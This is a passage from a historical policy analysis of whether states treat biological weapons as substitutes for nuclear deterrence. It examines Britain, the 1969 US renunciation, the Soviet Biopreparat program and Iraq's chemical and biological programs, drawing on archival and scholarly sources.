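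Britain's case fits the idea of substitution better than almost any other. Britain had little unrest at home and still had a rival with biological weapons, the combination that preceded five of the seven program starts in Poor Toulabi's data. One obvious difference is that Britain now had nuclear weapons. Poor Toulabi, Cross, and Carus agree that nuclear strategy displaced the biological program.

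Nuclear weapons could have displaced Britain's biological weapons program in two ways. They may have met the need for a weapon that could devastate the Soviet Union, or they may have drawn money and scientists away from the program. Britain was short of both in the 1950s, and a hydrogen bomb was expensive. If Britain stopped because its need was met, a failing nuclear deterrent might revive that need in a lagging power. If it stopped because it lacked the resources for both programs, such a state, rushing to rebuild its nuclear forces, would have even less to spare for biological weapons.

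Britain also had an ally with a large biological program. The United States continued its offensive work until 1969 and shared research with Britain and Canada, so Britain could close its own program and the alliance would still be able to retaliate in kind.

Poor Toulabi also connects the end of France's biological work to a shift towards nuclear weapons. But in 1967 the French nuclear force was still small and vulnerable. It consisted of bombers, which an enemy could have destroyed on their airfields, and the first French missile submarine did not go on patrol until 1972. If nuclear weapons made the biological program seem unnecessary, they apparently did so before France had a secure second-strike capability, when it had the bomb and expected a better force soon.

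### Nixon's decision

The American decision is much better documented. In April 1969 Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, asked for a review of chemical and biological policy. The National Security Archive finds that he acted partly because he expected public criticism. The military was using tear gas and herbicides on a huge scale in Vietnam, and thousands of sheep had died near an Army test site in Utah the year before. In May Henry Kissinger ordered the review on Nixon's behalf in *National Security Study Memorandum 59*. By October the National Security Council staff had concluded that the country had "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on these weapons.

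Kissinger, the national security adviser, discussed the question with officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies on 30 October, in a meeting recorded in the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969). The State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, his notes for the meeting, lists three choices for biological weapons: keep a full arsenal, keep only agents that incapacitate people, or keep only research. Most agencies seemed to agree on research for defence alone, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff might want more.

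The notes give two main reasons why the United States gave up biological weapons. Retaliation and deterrence with them were "doubtful at best", and nobody could be sure that the weapons would work or that their users could control them. Giving them up was also less risky because the United States had laboratories and an existing factory in readiness, so it could "move quickly" to make them again.

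In the notes on chemical weapons, Kissinger's staff observed that without a chemical arsenal the United States would have to rely on nuclear weapons and on the enemy's uncertainty. Preparing for an all-out chemical war would have cost at least $2 billion to $3 billion, which the Pentagon thought excessive, partly because the nuclear arsenal would influence any enemy's decision.

Yet the United States kept its chemical weapons. A later American review, the State Department's *Paper Prepared by the National Security Study Memorandum 192 Ad Hoc Group*, still did not settle whether nuclear weapons could deter a chemical attack as credibly as chemical weapons could. The United States had the same nuclear arsenal when it made both decisions, so confidence in that arsenal cannot explain why Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept chemical ones. Doubts about whether biological weapons would work,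 and whether anyone could control them, explain the difference much better.

Nuclear weapons did matter to Nixon himself. William Safire, one of his speechwriters, later recalled asking whether the country should keep a few biological weapons as a deterrent. Nixon replied that the United States would never use them, and that if anyone used germs against Americans, he would "nuke 'em". Nuclear weapons were a reason the country didn't need biological ones, but Nixon had already decided that biological weapons were no good as a deterrent.

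The timing also shows that confidence in nuclear weapons was not enough to make the United States give up biological ones. Its biological program expanded during the 1950s, while its nuclear arsenal grew from a few hundred warheads to more than 18,000 and its nuclear lead was enormous. American policy on gas warfare also loosened. In 1950 it allowed gas only in retaliation, but around 1960 members of the National Security Council were contrasting that rule with the looser one then in force. When Nixon gave up biological weapons, the Soviet Union was catching up in long-range missiles and the American lead was disappearing, although the United States never lost its ability to carry out nuclear retaliation.

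The United States also had reason to fear other countries' biological weapons more than it valued its own. A draft policy from the Johnson administration, published by the State Department, was based on the view that the spread of these weapons to new states was against American interests, and it was meant to avoid encouraging other governments by example. A cheap way of killing large numbers of people offered little to a superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons but a lot to its weaker enemies.

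In *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the biological weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker finds it plausible that this fear influenced Nixon. Secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a massive scale. Tucker thinks Nixon renounced them partly to give other countries the misleading impression that they had little military value. If he is right, the American decision is questionable evidence that the weapons are useless, because the government wanted people to draw that conclusion.

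Finally, renouncing biological weapons was politically useful. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* reports that Laird had told his staff to stop using the term "CBW" because it lumped two different programs together. Separating them let Nixon win credit for giving up biological weapons while he kept chemical weapons and went on using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Kissinger recorded the decisions in *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* on 25 November 1969, including support for a British draft treaty that became the basis of the BWC. Canada, which had a nuclear-armed ally and also feared bad publicity, gave up its program at about the same time.

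### Would losing confidence reverse the decision?

Nuclear weapons may have made it easier for states to close biological programs, even if lacking nuclear weapons was not a reason to open one. Both countries with well-documented decisions later had some cause to doubt their nuclear forces, which allows a rough test of this idea.

In the 1970s Britain worried that Soviet missile defences around Moscow would stop its submarine-launched missiles. It responded with Chevaline, a secret project to add decoys and better-protected warheads. Chevaline cost about £1 billion and entered service in 1982. In the late 1970s many American strategists feared that Soviet missiles had become accurate enough to destroy most of the US silo-based missiles. The United States built new land-based and submarine-launched missiles and then began work on missile defence. No evidence has emerged that either country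 reopened an offensive biological program. The United States resumed making chemical weapons in 1987, but its stated purpose was to deter Soviet chemical attack.

This is a useful but limited test, because American submarines remained very hard to find and Britain had the support of the United States. A state that expected to lose its whole deterrent would be in a much worse position.

Even so, several reasons for abandoning these programs would still apply if a state lost confidence in its nuclear deterrent. A rival's better missile defences or submarine detection would not make an epidemic easier to control. The threat of nuclear retaliation for a biological attack would be weaker, so a government might want biological weapons to deter such an attack in kind, provided it thought its rival had them. That would not show that biological weapons could protect the country from nuclear attack.

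Restarting a program is also harder than continuing one. A leader may be able to end a program simply because few people will defend it. In 1969 a closed program still had a factory, trained staff and no treaty in its way, which is why Kissinger could treat renunciation as reversible in his notes. Within a few years the United States had destroyed its stockpile and signed the BWC. To restart today, a government in that position would need a leader willing to break the treaty, people able to do the work, and enough secrecy to finish it.

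These obstacles work best against states that have ended their programs. If the US government is right that Russia and North Korea still have theirs, either state could respond to a loss of confidence in its nuclear deterrent by spending more on its existing program, without having to start a new one.

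## The Soviet program: biological weapons alongside a large nuclear arsenal

The Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons program in history while it had thousands of nuclear warheads. If biological weapons were substitutes for nuclear weapons, the program should have grown when Soviet leaders doubted their nuclear forces and shrunk when they trusted them. The program clearly followed that pattern only for a few years in the late 1960s, and even then there is another explanation.

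### From typhus to the atomic bomb

The program began in 1928, twenty-one years before the first Soviet nuclear test. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces it to the army's experience of disease and German gas. Disease had caused more Russian casualties than weapons in each of the previous three wars, and typhus alone struck 20 to 30 million people between 1918 and 1922. After the head of the army's chemical warfare agency reported that biological warfare was feasible, a secret decree set up offensive and defensive programs. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) points out that no other country had such a program at the time.

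Three things encouraged the Soviet government to expand its biological weapons program after the Second World War. Soviet troops captured staff from Unit 731, Japan's biological warfare unit in Manchuria. Moscow learned that the United States, Britain and Canada had worked on biological weapons together. And Theodor Rosebury, who had run a laboratory in the American program, published an article and a book about biological warfare. The book was subtitled *Biological Warfare and How to Avoid It*, but some Soviet weapons scientists later said that Rosebury's writings did more than anything else to persuade their government to expand the program.

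A new military institute at Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, took on its first scientists in 1949, the year of the first Soviet nuclear test. The evidence suggests that the biological program more likely grew to match what other countries had. Some of the growth could still have been a stopgap, because the Soviet nuclear force was far behind the American one throughout the 1950s.

By the late 1960s the program was stagnating, and Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who worked in it, recalled that the military command considered closing it because it produced so little. Zilinskas gives two probable reasons for the stagnation. The first is that most of the highest defence officials had come to think that nuclear weapons far surpassed biological and chemical ones, which is what substitution predicts. The second, which he thinks may have mattered more, is the influence of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who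 rejected genetics and had crippled Soviet biology for decades with the support of Stalin and Khrushchev. A program with so little to show might have lost support even without nuclear weapons.

Some Soviet officials were still interested. In a Central Committee index, the former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff found a reference to a secret decree of August 1967 that called for preparations to match American work on chemical and biological weapons. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet strategist, later said that chemical weapons had lost their significance once nuclear weapons arrived, but that the Soviet Union still matched everything the United States had in that field because it could not let the United States be superior.

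### Ovchinnikov's memorandum

The program revived because of Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with good political connections. Born in 1934, he became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970 and was soon one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo. Genetic engineering was just emerging in the West, and he knew that Soviet biology was falling further behind. In 1970 or 1971 he reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum arguing that the country needed the new biology for weapons. This account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, a later defector, who had heard about the memorandum from friends in the Academy but had not read it.

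Several weapons scientists said that Ovchinnikov had little personal interest in biological weapons and wanted money and influence for his field. In a possibly apocryphal remark, he said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". In slides published by the University of Maryland (2013), Leitenberg also describes the scientists' motive as parochial, a competition for research money.

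Ovchinnikov also needed a military ally, and he found one in General Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor who had run the biological program since the 1950s. Some of Smirnov's colleagues thought his weapons were ineffective and, given the growing nuclear arsenal, unnecessary. Genetic engineering gave him an answer to the complaint that they were ineffective. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, disliked thinking about military questions and left most of them to the Defence Ministry, so few people outside the military could object.

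The Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the biological weapons program at the end of 1971. Four months later the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and when it ratified the treaty in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

The Soviet biological weapons program kept growing while the nuclear arsenal expanded from about 12,000 warheads in 1970 to about 30,000 in 1980. By the late 1970s, the General Staff was increasingly confident of its position. This timing does not fit the idea that biological weapons were a replacement for failing nuclear forces.

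### Biopreparat

In 1973 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, mainly to develop biological weapons. The organisation also made medicines and other civilian products, partly as cover. The 15th Directorate of the General Staff funded and supervised it. The armed forces also had their own institutes, and the ministries of agriculture and health and the Academy of Sciences contributed research. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, including at least seven or eight plants that were ready to begin mass production if the government expected a major war.

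Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* puts the program's total staff at about 65,000, including roughly 30,000 in Biopreparat, 15,000 under the 15th Directorate and 10,000 in the agriculture ministry. These figures come largely from Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992. Other sources say only that the program employed tens of thousands. Estimates of the number of military sites also vary, from five in Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* to "a dozen or so" in Smithson's article.

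The people involved in the program are hard to count, partly because far more contributed to it than officially knew its purpose. At Vector, a large virus institute in Siberia, only 30 of the 4,200 staff were cleared to know that the work was offensive. Officials told the others that they were doing civilian research or defending the country against American germ weapons. Many guessed the truth, and Domaradskij thought that only a child could have missed it.

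No reliable figure for the program's total cost has emerged. Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin, argued that biological weapons cost a small fraction of what other weapons did. A low cost would have made the program easier to approve, but it does not explain why a country that could afford a vast nuclear arsenal also wanted biological weapons.

### Did Moscow think the Americans were cheating?

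Perhaps Soviet leaders pursued biological weapons alongside their nuclear arsenal because they did not believe Nixon had given up biological weapons in 1969. The KGB regularly told Soviet weapons scientists that the American program continued in secret. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that his visit had been superficial.

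American intelligence had helped create this suspicion. From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army used double agents to mislead Moscow about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, some of their messages claimed that the United States still had a covert offensive program. The National Security Council learned of this only in 1971 and had it stopped. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

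Leitenberg thinks the deception made no difference. None of the officials and scientists he asked had heard of it, and it does not appear in any account of the 1971 memorandum or in the Central Committee papers that researchers later obtained. The papers are weak evidence, though, because they date from 1986 to 1992, at least fifteen years after the decision. Zilinskas gives more weight to Soviet distrust. He suspects senior intelligence officers knew the American program had closed, but thinks they may have passed on exaggerated reports because those reports helped win funding for new weapons.

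Leitenberg's slides suggest a more cynical motive, which was that the American withdrawal gave Moscow a chance to gain an advantage no rival would match. Some officials may have thought the Americans were cheating and wanted biological weapons to deter American ones, or at least to match them, while others may have thought the Americans had stopped and wanted a lead. Neither motive required any doubt about Soviet nuclear weapons.

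The best case for substitution rests on how the Soviet General Staff saw the nuclear balance. Around 1970 it thought the United States was well ahead in missile quality, in putting several warheads on one missile, and in nuclear command and control. Zilinskas infers that Soviet planners expected to come out of a nuclear war in much worse condition than the Americans. An epidemic among the American survivors might have evened the outcome.

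Even if planners reasoned this way, the biological weapons would have supplemented a nuclear attack, not replaced it. The General Staff responded directly to its nuclear weakness by building better missiles as fast as it could. The reasoning attributed to the planners is Zilinskas's reconstruction, since no Soviet document setting it out has become public.

### What were the weapons for?

There is little evidence that the Soviet Union planned to follow the nuclear bombing of American cities with waves of plague to kill any survivors, though popular accounts such as the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describe such a plan with confidence. Cross and Carus write that so little is known about Soviet biological doctrine that it is fair to ask whether the military ever had one. Zilinskas notes that the words "biology" and "biological" do not appear in the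 two volumes of Soviet interviews by Hines and colleagues.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who co-wrote a long history of the program, asked every weapons scientist they interviewed how the military meant to use the weapons. None of the scientists had the clearance to know, so they gave what Zilinskas calls "educated conjectures", based on remarks by military colleagues. Pasechnik and Alibek, the two most important defectors, also gave accounts.

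| Planned use | Who described it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Against Americans who survived a nuclear attack | Alibek and some of the scientists | Leitenberg found no Soviet biological weapon that could reach the US mainland |
| Against military targets behind the front in Europe | Alibek and some of the scientists | Militarily plausible, but no war plan has come to light |
| Against China's much larger population | Many of the scientists | A contagious disease could have spread back across the border |
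| In secret against cities | Pasechnik | An attack that nobody can trace cannot serve as a threat |

The Soviet Union and China had fought along their border in 1969. The Soviet Union had overwhelming nuclear superiority over China, but nuclear weapons might have been a poor way to stop large numbers of people crossing a border 4,300 kilometres long. Biological weapons used for that purpose would have complemented the nuclear arsenal, not substituted for it.

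Public accounts rely most on Alibek's testimony. In *Biohazard*, Alibek says he was first deputy chief of Biopreparat from 1988 to 1992, so he was well placed to know about its institutes and factories. He also claimed to have helped revise the military's list of biological weapons in 1989 and said that some were meant for long-range missiles. Leitenberg rejects the missile claim. Alibek did not make it when American officials debriefed him, and US intelligence does not believe it. The CIA and the Pentagon also concluded that he exaggerated how much the program could produce, although the size of the plants astonished Western visitors.

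Alibek therefore seems a better witness on Biopreparat than on the General Staff's plans. The military ran the larger and more important part of the program, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies says that outsiders still know almost nothing about that part. Leitenberg's slides raise the possibility that there was no real plan. A few officials and scientists may have kept a huge weapons program going without anyone deciding whom the weapons would be used against, or in what circumstances.

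### Gorbachev's five-year plan

The 1980s provide a more direct test, because Soviet leaders feared both an American first strike and Reagan's missile defence program. According to Smithson, in the winter of 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev approved a five-year biological weapons plan worth about a billion dollars, which included new production facilities. A few months earlier, the government had completed its plans for getting missiles through an American defence. From these dates alone, a historian might well conclude that the biological plan was part of the same response.

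The director of Ovchinnikov's old institute has said that government decrees of 1973, 1981 and 1985 authorised what he calls its "biosecurity" work. The last two came in the years of greatest nuclear anxiety, but they may simply have followed the budget cycle, since new Soviet five-year plans began in 1981 and 1986.

No public evidence links the biological plan to missile defence. Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, kept papers on both subjects. The papers include a proposal, mentioned in Hoffman's slides for the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011), to put 38 warheads on a single heavy missile. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* reports Hoffman's finding that Gorbachev rejected a "colossal new plan" for a Soviet version of Reagan's system. The biological papers are about a different concern from these nuclear and space weapons plans.

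By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing biological weapons because it worried that the talks on banning chemical weapons might bring foreign inspectors into Soviet plants. It considered destroying the existing stockpile within about eighteen months while keeping the rest of the program, though the military delayed the work for years. Leaders who saw biological weapons as insurance against losing their nuclear deterrent would have had a strong reason to keep the stockpile, but the Soviet leaders were prepared to give it up as long as they could continue the research and keep it secret.

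The evidence for the five-year plan itself is also limited, since Smithson relies mainly on Alibek. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, says Gorbachev's role in the program is unclear before May 1990, when a colleague sent him a memorandum about it. Leitenberg is certain from the Politburo papers that Gorbachev knew about the illegal program when he denied it to Western leaders. Neither view explains why he would have approved more money for the program.

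### A secret weapon deters nobody

In February 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, who headed the armed forces, announced that the Soviet Union was "fully prepared" to use poison gas and germs on an aggressor's own soil if its enemies used them first. This was a clear example of in-kind deterrence. Other Soviet leaders thought he had been grossly indiscreet, because he had more or less admitted that the Soviet Union had the weapons.

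After 1972 no Soviet leader could repeat the threat without admitting to breaking a treaty. Zilinskas writes that secrecy preserved the chance of surprising an enemy but removed any deterrent value. American intelligence badly underestimated the program until Pasechnik defected, and weapons Washington did not know about could hardly have deterred it.

Koblentz (2003), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, argues that secrecy also weakens civilian control. By 1990 perhaps only four officials, including Gorbachev, knew everything about the Soviet program, and military officers routinely lied to the rest of the leadership. A lagging power that hid a similar program might struggle to know what its own weapons could do, let alone persuade an enemy to fear them.

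### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from the military plant at Sverdlovsk after workers failed to replace a filter, and the wind carried it over part of the city and several villages. At least 68 people died, according to the National Security Archive. The authorities moved patients to a separate hospital, barred mourners from the funerals, and for more than a decade blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

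This was blowback in peacetime, from a weapon the Soviet Union had not used. A contagious disease could have done much more harm. A few years earlier, an outdoor test on an island in the Aral Sea had infected a scientist on a passing research ship with smallpox. The disease reached the port of Aralsk and killed several people before officials contained it.

The Soviet leadership responded to the Sverdlovsk accident by closing the plant and moving its production to Kazakhstan. It continued the program even though the accident had killed dozens of Soviet citizens and given the United States its best reason yet to suspect a treaty violation.

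### Exposure and an unfinished end

Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest. Alibek, who had not yet defected, took the Soviet reply to the Foreign Ministry, where Viktor Karpov, a deputy minister, told him he knew that none of the reply was true. Karpov had reason to know, because that January his ministry had proposed a little more openness about Sverdlovsk and retreated within a day when the defence minister objected.

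Western leaders and diplomats raised the biological weapons program as many as fifteen times by July 1991 without success. Gorbachev was losing Eastern Europe and would soon lose the Soviet Union itself, and Britain and the United States did not want to weaken him further by going public. Western experts visited several sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious.

In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that the program had existed and had broken the convention. In April he ordered it to stop, but he never kept his promise to dismiss the officials who had run it. In September, Russia agreed to let British and American experts into its military laboratories. Its negotiators then argued over definitions and demanded access to American medical laboratories abroad, and the process had collapsed by 1996.

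Foreign money and inspections helped convert Biopreparat's institutes to civilian work, and the stockpile was probably gone by 1991. But the three main military laboratories have stayed closed to outsiders, and Vladimir Putin's government withdrew Yeltsin's admission about the program, so it is unclear how much of it survived.

### An addition to the nuclear arsenal

The Soviet case gives little support to the third premise, that leaders who doubt their nuclear deterrent will treat another weapon as its replacement. The known reasons for the 1971 expansion are a scientist's ambition, a general's need to save his program, suspicion of the Americans and the hope of getting ahead of them. Nuclear inferiority may have helped the proposal through the General Staff, but the resulting weapons supplemented a nuclear arsenal that was growing quickly.

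The premise could still hold for another state, because the Soviet Union never lost its nuclear deterrent. Its leaders also broke a treaty they had just signed and continued the program after an accident killed their own citizens, for weapons they did not clearly need. A government that feared for its survival would have a much stronger motive. But it would also have to let its enemy know that the weapons existed, which Soviet leaders spent two decades avoiding.

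## Iraq, Syria, Egypt and South Africa

Iraq never had a nuclear weapon, and it lost what looked like its best route to one on 7 June 1981, when Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Over the next decade, it built a large chemical arsenal and a smaller biological one. Unlike the Soviet Union after 1972, it also threatened its enemies openly. Iraq is therefore a closer example than most countries of how a government responds when a stronger rival takes away its nuclear option.

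### Iraq before and after Osirak

Much of the evidence comes from *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion. The group questioned Saddam Hussein, president from 1979 to 2003, and many of his senior officials. Some talked freely, but others expected to stand trial and avoided saying anything that might incriminate them.

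All three of Iraq's programs were older than the Israeli strike.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 1968 | Nuclear research begins |
| 1971 | Iraq starts to consider nuclear weapons, fearing an Israeli arsenal |
| 1970s | First chemical and biological weapons research; the biological work stops in 1978 |
| 1975–76 | Iraq buys the Osirak reactor from France |
| September 1980 | Iraq invades Iran |
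| June 1981 | Israel destroys Osirak |
| 1981 | Iraq brings its chemical weapons work together in a much larger project |
| 1983 | Iraq begins using chemical weapons against Iran |
| 1983 or 1985 | Iraq revives the biological program |
| April 1990 | Iraq orders usable biological weapons as quickly as possible |

The strike most clearly affected the nuclear program, though not as Israel intended. Saddam put more resources into the program afterward and hid it. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, argues that the reactor was a poor source of bomb material. Estimates of the time it needed to produce enough for one weapon ranged from about a year to thirty years. French technicians worked there constantly and would probably have noticed any diversion. France could then have cut off the fuel.

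Braut-Hegghammer goes further in *Revisiting Osirak*, finding that the attack set off a secret weapons program where none had existed before. Iraq had to take a slower and more difficult technical route, but ten years later it was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon. According to Reiter, however, Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb in defiance of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no program existed before the attack. Perhaps the order led to little organised work until the strike made it urgent. On either account, Iraq responded to the loss of a nuclear reactor mainly by trying harder to get nuclear weapons.

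The war with Iran explains Iraq's chemical program much better than the strike on the Osirak reactor does. Iran had a far larger population and its commanders accepted enormous casualties, so Iraq wanted a weapon that would stop massed infantry. The new chemical project started in the same year as the strike, but Iraq had already been fighting for months by then.

Iraq's biological program is harder to explain. Smithson writes that Iraqi leaders turned to biological weapons as a "strategic alternative" after the Osirak strike, and dates the restart to 1983. The Iraq Survey Group says that Iraq rebuilt its laboratories between 1979 and 1985 but did little military work in them, apart from research on assassination. It dates the program's revival to 1985, at the height of the Iran-Iraq War and four years after the strike. Smithson also gives two other causes. Officials became more interested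 in biological weapons because chemical ones seemed to be working on the battlefield, and a university professor, Nassir al-Hindawi, had proposed developing them.

The "stopgap" explanation that Iraqi officials gave UN inspectors is the most direct evidence of substitution from any of these countries, and there is no good reason to dismiss it. But the officials were explaining a banned program to people who could prolong sanctions, and a stopgap against Israel would have sounded better than a plan to attack Saudi cities. The strike probably made biological weapons more attractive by delaying Iraq's nuclear bomb, but it was one cause among several. The biological program remained small, with about 500 staff by Smithson's estimate.

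### What Saddam wanted a bomb for

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011) describes a private meeting on 27 March 1979 at which Saddam set out a plan for a "patient war" against Israel. Iraq would get a nuclear weapon from the Soviet Union so that Israel could not use its own nuclear weapons as a threat. Arab armies could then fight a long conventional war to recover the land they had lost in 1967. Brands and Palkki (2011), in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, conclude that he wanted nuclear weapons mainly for offensive purposes, although he also thought they would make Iraq safer.

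Chemical weapons might make Israel hesitate before bombing Iraq, but they were unlikely to persuade it to accept defeat in a conventional war without using its nuclear arsenal. Saddam also had Iran in mind. His vice president, Taha Yasin Ramadan, told the Iraq Survey Group that Saddam sped up Iraq's nuclear program in the late 1980s because he was worried about Iran's.

### Chemical weapons against Iran

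Iraq used chemical weapons from August 1983 until its war with Iran ended in 1988, first to break up Iranian mass attacks and later to support its own offensives. It also used them on its Kurdish population, killing thousands of civilians in an air attack on the town of Halabja on 16 March 1988.

Saddam came out of the war with Iran convinced that chemical weapons had saved him, and Ramadan agreed. They may have overestimated the weapons' effect, since Iraq also had more tanks and aircraft, money from the Gulf states and help from American intelligence, while Iran was running out of all kinds of equipment. Saddam also credited a ground offensive and the missiles that Iraq fired at Tehran in early 1988. Those missiles carried conventional explosives, but many residents fled, partly because they feared that the next ones would carry gas.

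Saddam had already considered the value of a threat in 1984, when he told his officers that using a weapon might achieve 40 percent of what they wanted, while holding it in the enemy's face might achieve 60 percent. "Keep getting 60 percent!" he said, according to Smithson. This describes deterrence fairly well, though his army was using the weapons at the time.

### The threat to Israel

In an April 1990 speech, Saddam denied having a nuclear weapons program and warned that "we will make fire eat up half of Israel" if it attacked Iraq. The Iraq Survey Group suggests he may have wanted to prevent another attack like the one on Osirak, because Israel might have been thinking of bombing a factory that allegedly made parts for a nuclear device.

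If so, Iraq was using its chemical weapons to protect its nuclear program until it could build a bomb. In practice they were a stopgap, and Saddam evidently still thought Iraq needed the bomb.

Israel responded with threats and did not attack, although nobody has shown that it was about to. The Federation of American Scientists reports that in July Israel's science minister, Yuval Ne'eman, whose responsibilities included the nuclear and missile programs, said Israel would retaliate in kind for a chemical attack.

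### Orders for the day Baghdad was gone

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, an American-led coalition prepared to drive it out. Just before the fighting began in January 1991, Iraq moved chemical and biological weapons, including 75 "special warheads" for its longer-range missiles, to airfields and other sites. Iraq later told UN inspectors that these weapons were to be used only if the enemy attacked Baghdad with nuclear weapons, and that field commanders had authority to retaliate on their own.

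If that is true, Iraq accepted the same kind of loss of control over chemical and biological weapons that the Soviet Union accepted over nuclear ones with Perimeter.

A recording from about the second week of January supports part of this account. Saddam told his officials that he wanted those who would use the weapons to have them as soon as possible, and that if he could not give the order, "you will hear somebody else's voice". That sounds like a chain of succession, in which commanders would still wait for an order rather than decide for themselves. According to Smithson, Saddam also wanted the list of targets sealed in writing in case something happened to him.

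The recording fits less well with the claim that the weapons were only for nuclear retaliation. Saddam named Riyadh, Jeddah and all the Israeli cities as targets, and in the published excerpts he did not make an attack depend on a nuclear strike. Smithson also cites a CIA report that Iraq planned a biological attack on Riyadh to follow an ordinary air raid, but cancelled it when the first aircraft were shot down. If the report is right, Iraq's restraint was partly luck. Iraq also had a strong reason to make its weapons look defensive when it told inspectors that its policy was purely retaliatory.

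Giving commanders this authority was dangerous even if Saddam meant it only as a last resort. Coalition bombing cut many of Iraq's communications, and an officer who had biological warheads and permission to use them might have lost contact with Baghdad and wondered whether the city still existed. The arrangement added to the risk of an accidental attack, and because Iraq seems not to have announced it at the time, it didn't give the Coalition another reason to hold back.

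### Who deterred whom in 1991

Iraq fired about forty missiles at Israel during the Gulf War, none with a chemical or biological warhead. Many Americans and Israelis believe that their governments' threats of retaliation deterred Iraq from using such warheads. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, examines Iraqi records captured in 2003 and concludes that the threats played only a minor part. In his account, Saddam thought he could hit Israel with these weapons and planned to do so under certain conditions, but the conditions never arose. Golov admits that the records are incomplete, because Saddam had told his staff not to write down anything about secret projects and set up a committee to erase what they had written.

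The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* argues instead that deterrence did work, for a combination of reasons. It rejects the idea that technical problems held Iraq back, because Hussein Kamel, the son-in-law who ran Saddam's weapons programs, told Saddam in January 1991 that everything was ready. Smithson thinks the biological weapons would have worked badly, but Saddam's decision depended on what he believed, and few people in Iraq told him bad news.

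The two accounts partly overlap. If Saddam meant to use the weapons only after a nuclear attack or a march on Baghdad, he held back partly because the Coalition did neither. He may have limited their use to those cases because he expected severe retaliation if he used them first. But the severity of American warnings was not enough to make them work. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam threatening terrible consequences if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields, and Iraq burned the oil fields anyway.

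It is harder to believe that Iraq's weapons deterred the Coalition. Saddam thought they were the reason Coalition troops stopped well short of Baghdad, and several of his officials told the Iraq Survey Group the same. But the Coalition had gone to war to free Kuwait. American leaders did not want to occupy Iraq, and they expected the Iraqi army to overthrow Saddam. His threats also failed to prevent almost six weeks of bombing, in which his chemical and biological facilities were among the main targets.

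The 1991 bombing of Iraq showed how hard it can be to destroy biological weapons before they are used. Coalition aircraft hit 19 storage bunkers but, according to Smithson, none of the places where Iraq had put its filled biological weapons. They also missed Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological production site, because the coalition did not know what it was. This would encourage a state looking for a weapon its rival could not find, although American intelligence then had far weaker tools than a leader in AI would have.

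### Secret destruction and a long bluff

In April 1991 the UN Security Council made lifting sanctions conditional on Iraq giving up its chemical, biological and nuclear programs and its longer-range missiles under international inspection. Saddam cheated by having Hussein Kamel secretly destroy the biological weapons before inspectors could see them, and by keeping Al Hakam while pretending it was a civilian plant.

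Saddam still had some interest in chemical weapons. In March 1991, with Coalition troops still in Iraq, his forces used nerve gas on Shia rebels in the south. All but two provinces were in revolt, and a former official said the regime wanted something "very quick and effective". This was the only chemical attack Saddam is known to have ordered during the crisis, and its victims had no means of retaliating.

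The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) describes how inspectors gradually worked out that Iraq was lying about its biological program. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. It also threatened to stop cooperating unless the Security Council made progress on lifting sanctions by the end of August. On 7 August, Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan. Within ten days Iraq had dropped the ultimatum, blamed him for hiding the program and admitted to filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. Inspectors had Al Hakam destroyed in 1996.

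Nobody could verify the secret destruction, and Iraq had also used it to hide other things. For example, Iraq said it had destroyed 89 missiles when it had destroyed only 83, to cover up its production of missile engines. By the mid-1990s Iraq had almost no usable chemical or biological weapons left, but because of the secret destruction it could not easily prove this even when it wanted to.

Saddam Hussein needed the UN to believe that he had disarmed so that it would lift sanctions, but he also needed Iran to suspect that he had not. The Iraq Survey Group found that he never resolved this contradiction. He thought that inconclusive inspections made Iran more cautious and that a report clearing Iraq would have exposed his weakness. A former minister gave a simpler explanation, that Saddam was too proud to admit he had nothing.

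Nobody knows whether Iraq's bluff deterred Iran, which had other reasons not to start another war. The bluff did help the United States make its case for the 2003 invasion. An uncertain threat may deter one enemy but persuade another to attack before the weapon is ready.

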